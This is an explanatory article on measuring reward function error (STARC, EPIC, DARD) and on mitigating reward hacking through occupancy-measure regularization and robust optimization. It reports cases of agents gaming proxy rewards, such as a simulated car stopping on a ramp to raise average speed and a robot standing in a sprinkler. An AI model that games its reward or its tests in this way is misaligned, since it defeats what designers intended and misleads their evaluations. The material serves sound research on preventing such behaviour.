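To study such errors, researchers needed a way to measure how wrong an inferred reward is. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) introduced a family of distances for this, called Standardised Reward Comparison metrics. The calculation has three steps.

The researcher first canonicalizes each reward, as in EPIC and DARD, but removes S'-redistribution as well as potential shaping. One suitable formula is

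C(R)(s, a, s') = E[R(s, a, S') − V(s) + γV(S')]

Here S' is drawn from the environment's actual transition probabilities, and V(s) is the expected return from s under some fixed policy, such as acting at random. Averaging over S' removes S'-redistribution. Shaping with a potential Φ lowers V(s) by Φ(s), so the shaping terms cancel.

The second step normalizes each canonical reward by dividing it by its overall size, so that scale does not matter. The third step uses an ordinary measure of distance to compare the results.

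In the example with the safe action, suppose the episode ends after one move. At equal odds, acting at random earns 1.5 on average under either reward. The canonical values are −0.5 for the risky action and 0.5 for the safe one under both rewards, so the distance is 0. At odds of 0.9 to 0.1, the values for the true reward stay the same, but those for the learned reward become 3.1 for the risky action and −3.1 for the safe one. After normalization the two rewards are exact opposites, so the distance is the greatest possible.

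### Soundness, completeness and the case against EPIC

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues judge a distance d by two properties. Let J₁ and J₂ be the expected returns under rewards R₁ and R₂, and let range₁ be the gap between the best and worst returns any policy can get under R₁. Suppose someone switches from policy π₁ to policy π₂ because R₂ ranks π₂ at least as high. The distance is sound if the loss always satisfies

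J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × range₁ × d(R₁, R₂)

The distance is complete if, for every pair of rewards, some such switch loses at least L × range₁ × d(R₁, R₂). The full definition adds a condition for rewards that make all policies equally good. U and L are positive constants that do not depend on the rewards. Soundness means that a small distance guarantees a small loss, and completeness means that a large loss is possible when the distance is large.

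Every STARC metric has both properties and gives a distance of zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Any two distances with both properties differ by at most constant factors. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues conclude that they have given "essentially a complete answer" to how to measure the distance between rewards.

EPIC has neither property. To see why it is not sound, consider one choice between two actions, each leading to X or Y with equal odds and ending the episode:

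| | Action a, to X | Action a, to Y | Action b, to X | Action b, to Y | Average for a | Average for b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R₁ | 101 | −99 | −100 | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| R₂ | 99 | −101 | −100 | 100 | −1 | 0 |

The large numbers average out, so they don't affect which action is better, but they dominate the correlation. With γ = 0.9 and uniform coverage, the EPIC distance is only about 0.006. Yet an agent trained on R₂ picks b and loses all the reward under R₁ that depended on its choice.

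This is consistent with the regret bound of Gleave and colleagues, which grows with the typical size of R₁. That size is about 47 here, while at most 1 unit of return can be lost. The two groups disagree about what a loss should be compared with. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues have the better argument, because a designer wants to know how much of the achievable reward is lost.

EPIC also fails completeness, even when one considers every possible environment. Suppose only one action in one state ever produces a reward. One reward function gives 1 if the action leads to state A and 0.1 if it leads to state B, and the other swaps these values. Both functions rank policies by how much they use that action, whatever the transition probabilities, but the EPIC distance between them is above zero.

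DARD is not complete either, because rewards for impossible moves can still affect its last average. Wulfe and colleagues did not prove a regret bound for it.

### How well STARC predicts regret

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues compared more than 200 distance measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. They mixed the rewards in each pair by varying amounts so that some pairs were close together. They then calculated how well each measure correlated with regret, which they scaled by the range of possible returns.

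| Measure | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| EPIC, original version | 0.778 |
| DARD, original version | 0.782 |
| STARC, with the same kind of norm | 0.856 |
| EPIC's canonical form, with its best norms | 0.830 |
| STARC, with its best norms | 0.873 |
| Best overall, which removes shaping but not S'-redistribution | 0.876 |

The STARC canonical form consistently beat EPIC's, doing better in 40 of 42 combinations of norms. But changing EPIC's norms closes about two thirds of the gap between the original EPIC and the comparable STARC metric. The best measure overall gives more weight to likely moves but is not a STARC metric. The normalized STARC metrics ranged from 0.707 to 0.873, and the weakest did worse than the original EPIC, so metrics that agree up to constant factors can still differ a lot in practice.

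The test also suited STARC. The researchers drew a separate random reward for every combination of state, action and next state, whereas rewards in real tasks usually vary more smoothly. Only about five of the 32 next states were realistically possible for each action, so most of the moves that EPIC compared were practically impossible.

The second experiment used Reacher, the simulated robot arm, where the researchers had to estimate V with a neural network and the distances by sampling. Distances could range from 0 to 2, with unrelated rewards about 1.41 apart. The distance between the true reward and a shaped version of it should have been 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimated distance from the true reward was 1.26 for a reward with a second, less important target, 1.38 for a random reward, and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward.

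The estimates are in the right order, which is enough for ranking candidates. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues suggest that the estimates are too high because the calculation turns all noise into positive distance. That doesn't fully explain the errors, because the last estimate is too low (it should have been 2). It looks more like noise moves every estimate towards the value for unrelated rewards. Either way, a researcher who got 0.90 could not tell that the two rewards were equivalent.

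### Whether a distance should depend on the environment

A STARC distance applies to one set of dynamics, meaning the probability of each next state. EPIC was built to avoid this dependence, and the transfer theorem supports that design. In the example with the safe action, a STARC metric gives a distance of 0 between the reward functions in training, but the agent makes the wrong choice after deployment.

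Skalse, Motwani and colleagues reply that one can use the dynamics of the deployment environment. The formula needs only sample moves, which any reinforcement learning setup can provide, so they do not consider the dependence on dynamics a meaningful limitation. This answer works when the designer has access to the deployment environment or an accurate simulator, but not for a household robot that will enter homes nobody has modelled. For such a robot, a researcher could calculate the STARC distance under several plausible sets of dynamics and use the largest result.

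In their appendix, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues also strengthen the case for EPIC by extending its bound to any two policies. Gleave and colleagues had proved it only for optimal policies. EPIC's guarantee is still weaker than STARC's, but it holds across environments rather than for a single one.

### Reception

Skalse and colleagues presented the invariance results at the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning, and *STARC* appeared at the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations. In a 2022 workshop paper, *A General Framework for Reward Function Distances*, Erik Jenner and colleagues had already called EPIC and DARD ad hoc and warned of "serious pathologies" in some settings.

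Most of the follow-up has been theoretical. In a plain-language summary, also titled *STARC* and posted on the forum LessWrong in February 2025, Skalse (2025) wrote that a main reason for developing the metrics was to study inaccurate models of human behaviour. The long article *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) combines the invariances, the metrics, inaccurate models and transfer in one theory. Skalse's Oxford thesis has the same title. There is little sign that developers have used STARC to check reward models before deployment.

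## Optimizing a proxy reward without losing true reward

Early theory suggested that training on an imperfect reward is rarely safe. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, modelled a designer who leaves some features of the world out of the reward. If the features compete for limited resources, the agent takes resources from the omitted ones, and under fairly general conditions the true value eventually falls without limit. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, called a proxy unhackable if no policy change can raise the proxy return while lowering the true return. Almost no proxy meets this definition, because both returns are averages over the occupancy measure, the share of time a policy spends in each state and action. Unless the proxy ranks all policies as the true reward does, or treats them all as equal,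 some small policy change raises one return and lowers the other.

### Hacking relative to a base policy

*A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw et al., 2025) sets a lower standard, defined relative to a base policy. The paper describes this policy as the behaviour the designer had in mind when writing the reward, or the behaviour that supplied the training data. A reward function is an r-correlated proxy if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns a lower true return than the base policy.

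The correlation requirement excludes cases that nobody would call hacking, such as training on the negative of the true reward. This gives terrible results, but the negative was never a reasonable proxy. The threshold excludes mediocre results, so a chatbot that ends up somewhat better than it started has not hacked its reward, even if it could have become much better.

In the traffic simulator, average speed is the proxy for a short commute, and the base policy imitates a standard model of human driving. An agent trained only to maximize average speed makes an autonomous car stop on the on-ramp and stay there. Cars on the highway no longer have to let anyone merge, so average speed rises, but the cars stuck on the ramp never arrive. The median true reward fell from −2,280 for the base policy to −57,380 for this agent. Human drivers almost never stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the correlation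 between proxy and true reward under the base policy did not reveal this problem.

Under this definition, the same trained policy can count as reward hacking when compared with a good base policy and as an improvement when compared with a poor one. Harmless potential shaping can also change the correlation r, because r is calculated from raw rewards, whereas EPIC removes shaping before it calculates a correlation.

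### A lower bound on the true reward

Their main theorem limits how much true reward a policy can lose. Let G̃ be the policy's gain in proxy return over the base policy and G its gain in true return, each in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Let μ and μ_b be the occupancy measures of the new policy and the base policy. The χ² divergence between them is

χ² = Σ (μ − μ_b)² / μ_b

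where the sum runs over all states and actions. A policy that confines itself to a fifth of what the base policy does, in the same proportions, has a χ² of 4. For a tenth, χ² is 9. If the new policy never does anything that the base policy never does, then

G ≥ (1/r) × (G̃ − √((1 − r²)χ²))

The proof is short. Rescale the true and proxy rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy, and call them Z and Z̃. The difference e = Z̃ − rZ is the part of the proxy that the true reward does not explain. Under the base policy it has mean 0 and variance 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r². Since returns are averages over the occupancy measure,

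G̃ − rG = Σ (μ − μ_b)e = Σ [√μ_b × e] × [(μ − μ_b)/√μ_b]

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds a sum of products by the product of the two root sums of squares, which here are √(1 − r²) and √χ². So G̃ − rG is at most √((1 − r²)χ²), and rearranging gives the theorem.

Suppose r = 0.8, so √(1 − r²) = 0.6, and training has raised the proxy return by 1.5 standard deviations. If the policy has moved from the base policy by χ² = 4, the true gain is at least (1.5 − 0.6 × 2)/0.8 = 0.375. If it has moved further, to χ² = 9, the bound for the same proxy gain falls to (1.5 − 0.6 × 3)/0.8 = −0.375, so the policy may have become worse than the base policy.

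Applying Cauchy–Schwarz to the proxy alone shows that G̃ cannot exceed √χ². A policy therefore has a guarantee at r = 0.8 only if G̃ is more than 60 percent of that limit. At r = 0.4, G̃ must be more than 92 percent of it.

If a learned reward's mean squared error on the base policy's data is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, r is at least 1 − ε. But Fluri, Lang and colleagues point out in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a reward model with low error on its data can still produce a policy with large regret, mainly because optimization changes which situations the policy encounters. This is possible under the theorem because, even at r = 0.99, a policy with a χ² of 10,000 could gain 14 standard deviations of proxy reward without any gain in true reward.

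The base policy has a bound of zero, so a perfect optimizer of the bound can never do worse than the base policy, but improvement is not guaranteed. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues constructed an environment where some policy is better under both rewards but no policy has a bound above zero. Some readers in online forums have also objected that the method heavily penalizes doing often what the base policy does rarely. The method is therefore most useful when the base policy is already capable.

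### Why the penalty uses occupancy and χ²

In RLHF, developers commonly keep a model close to its starting point by penalizing the KL divergence between action distributions. This penalty compares the probabilities of actions in each state but doesn't account for where those actions lead.

The difference matters when small changes accumulate. In the blood glucose simulator, the proxy prioritizes the cost of insulin, while the true reward measures the patient's health risk. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step has a similar action distribution, but it can still push the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

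A small change in an agent's actions can cause a much larger change in the states it visits. Suppose an agent starts in a good state and has a 1 percent chance per step of falling permanently into a bad one. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, it spends about 50 percent of its discounted time in the good state. If the chance rises to 2 percent, that share falls to 34 percent. The KL divergence between the two state distributions is about 0.057, but the average KL divergence between the action distributions is only 0.0013. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that for a very broad class of action penalties, however the designer scales the penalty, there is an environment in which a policy improves the penalized objective but loses true reward.

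*Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization*, a 2023 workshop paper, argued for regularizing occupancy measures before the theorem was developed. It introduced the training algorithm and tested it on a gridworld and a vehicle-control task. The version that appeared at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations added the correlation-based definition and a reason to prefer χ² to KL.

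KL is less sensitive than χ² to large increases in the probability of rare events, because KL grows with the logarithm of the ratio μ/μ_b, while χ² grows with the ratio itself. Suppose a language model gives a certain nonsensical answer one time in a million, and training raises this to one time in a hundred. The KL divergence is only about 0.08, but χ² is about 100. If the reward model overrates that answer by 1,000 points, the policy gains an average of 10 points of proxy reward with little increase in KL. Forum discussions have connected the theorem with this problem, known as "catastrophic Goodhart", in which a policy can get an arbitrarily high proxy reward under a tiny KL penalty without any true improvement when very large errors are not rare enough.

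### How ORPO works

Nobody can calculate the occupancy measure exactly in a large environment. Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO) estimates the ratio μ/μ_b with a second neural network, called a discriminator. Each round of training has five steps:

1. Run the current policy and the base policy to collect trajectories from both.
2. Train the discriminator to tell which policy produced each state and action. A perfectly trained discriminator outputs d(s, a) = log(μ/μ_b).
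3. Estimate χ² as the average of e^d − 1 over the current policy's data.
4. Replace each proxy reward R̃ with R̃ − (λ/√χ²)(e^d − 1), which lowers the reward for anything the current policy does more often than the base policy.
5. Update the policy on the new rewards with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

The theorem's recommended penalty weight is λ = σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy. A better proxy therefore needs a weaker penalty. Calculating r requires some true rewards, so a designer would have to either score a sample of the base policy's behaviour or guess r.

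In practice, Laidlaw and colleagues also cap the penalty, because the exponential can become huge and training without a cap failed with numerical errors. Making the cap ten times larger or smaller had little effect on the results, but any cap weakens the penalty on extreme events, and that penalty was the main argument for χ².

### Results in five environments

Three of the test environments come from Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), who studied how reward hacking depends on the type of error in the reward and on the strength of optimization. Besides traffic and glucose, these include a pandemic simulator in which the agent sets lockdown levels and the proxy omits political costs. Laidlaw and colleagues added a gridworld in which a robot waters tomatoes. Its proxy gives extra reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear watered. The fifth environment was RLHF with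 a small language model.

The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best coefficient for each penalty. Higher is better. Traffic and glucose rewards are in thousands. "State occupancy" ignores which action the agent took.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomatoes | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
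| Action KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| Action χ² | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| State occupancy KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | 7.07 | same as action |
| State occupancy χ² | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | 9.07 | same as action |
| State-action occupancy KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 | same as action |
| State-action occupancy χ² | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | same as action |
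| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 | not run |

Optimizing the proxy without a penalty led to reward hacking in every task. The evidence for occupancy penalties is strongest in the glucose task, where action penalties gave no improvement and the best occupancy penalty closed 86 percent of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward. In the pandemic task, the best χ² penalty closed 16 percent of that gap, while KL closed 21 percent. In the traffic task, the state-occupancy χ² penalty barely improved on the base policy and did worse than both action penalties. The claim that occupancy penalties consistently perform best therefore depends on picking the better of two versions for each task.

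The main table also understates how well the two occupancy KL penalties perform in the tomato task. The full results include medians of 7.62 and 7.32 for these penalties, compared with 7.07 and 6.86 in the table, although χ² still performs much better.

A more serious problem is that Laidlaw and colleagues chose the coefficients using the true reward, which a designer would not have. In the traffic environment, halving the best coefficient for the state-action χ² penalty made some runs collapse, and dividing it by four gave a median of −54,350, almost as bad as no penalty.

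The full results partly address this objection. With the state-action χ² penalty, λ = 0.2σ was the best setting tested in traffic, glucose and tomatoes. In the pandemic task it scored −12.18, about the same as the base policy. A designer who used this setting would have avoided hacking in all four tasks. But this rule could be identified only in hindsight, and it corresponds to a correlation of 0.98.

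A stronger penalty was not always safer. Under the theorem, λ never needs to exceed σ, and at λ = σ a perfect optimizer cannot do worse than the base policy. In the glucose task, however, training with λ = σ gave a true reward of −113,300, well below the base policy's −72,600. The loss must therefore come from the approximations in training.

### What the language model results support

The RLHF experiment compares χ² and KL penalties, but it cannot compare occupancy penalties with action penalties because the two are identical in this setting. The model receives a prompt, gives one response and gets a reward, so its actions do not affect which prompts come next. Training also needs no discriminator, since the ratio can be computed from the models' own probabilities.

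The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the proxy was a reward model with 70 million. A reward model with 8 billion parameters served as the true reward. It is only a model of human preferences, and Laidlaw and colleagues did not train on it directly because they found that a policy could hack it too.

The best χ² penalty scored 16.94 and the best KL penalty 16.81, a difference of about half the standard deviation across KL runs (0.27). Another language model judged the χ² policy's answers better than the base policy's 52.8 percent of the time, compared with 51.5 percent for KL. These differences are too small to show that χ² produces better models, but the evidence that it is more stable is more convincing. One of the five KL runs won only 11.9 percent of comparisons, while the worst χ² run won 52.0 percent. Policies trained with the χ² penalty also beat the base policy over a hundredfold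 range of coefficients, compared with about threefold for KL.

Occupancy should matter more for agents that use tools or work over many turns, because their actions change what they encounter next. Their rewards are also often proxies, such as whether code passes unit tests (Rogero, 2026, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*). Laidlaw and colleagues did not test language models in such settings.

### Training against the worst possible true reward

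Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same definition but train against an imagined opponent. For each policy, the opponent picks the worst true reward that still has correlation r with the proxy. The policy then tries to do as well as possible under that reward. They solved the opponent's problem exactly, which gives a tighter bound:

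G ≥ rG̃ − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G̃²)

In the earlier example, the guaranteed gain at χ² = 4 rises from 0.375 to 0.41, and the possible loss at χ² = 9 shrinks from 0.375 to 0.36. For policies that raise the proxy return, the old and new bounds cross zero at the same point, G̃ = √((1 − r²)χ²). The new bound is therefore more accurate but does not prove any additional policy safe.

Liu and colleagues also found a fault in ORPO's training. In the traffic task, the discriminator's loss stayed near 1.4, which was its starting value and about what guessing would produce. When they trained the discriminator for much longer in their own implementation, its loss fell below 0.2. Laidlaw and colleagues had checked their discriminator in the glucose task and found it accurate, so the fault may not affect every environment.

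Better discriminator training had mixed effects on the true reward, as the next table shows. The traffic figures in that table are not in thousands and cannot be compared with those above. "Linear max-min" assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features.

| Method | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomatoes | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −1,004 | −12.01 | −79.7 | 5.96 | 15.97 |
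| ORPO | −666 | −12.84 | −49.7 | 9.10 | 16.51 |
| ORPO, longer discriminator training | −799 | −11.06 | −48.3 | 7.96 | not run |
| Max-min | −750 | −11.01 | −48.2 | 8.24 | 16.32 |
| Linear max-min | −675 | −9.90 | not run | not run | not run |

ORPO still had the highest true reward in traffic, tomatoes and RLHF. In the pandemic task, its true reward fell below the base policy's, which counts as hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' own definition. Both max-min methods improved on the base policy in that task. The comparison is somewhat uncertain because, in a separate sweep of coefficients on the tomato task, Liu and colleagues got ORPO scores below 1 at settings where Laidlaw and colleagues had reported about 8 or 9. The difference has no obvious explanation.

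Max-min did far better than ORPO on worst-case return, which it optimizes. In traffic, its worst case was 268 standard deviations below the base policy, compared with about 19,600 for ORPO. But copying the base policy would score zero on this measure, and every max-min and ORPO policy in the main comparison scored below zero. Most of these policies still improved the true reward, though nothing guaranteed it. They improved it because the actual true rewards were much less unfavorable than the worst ones the correlation allows.

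The linear version obtained positive guarantees of 0.20 standard deviations in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic task when the opponent could use only the proxy's features. The guarantees fell to −0.12 and −0.17 when Liu and colleagues let the opponent use the true reward's features instead, including the political cost that the pandemic proxy omits.
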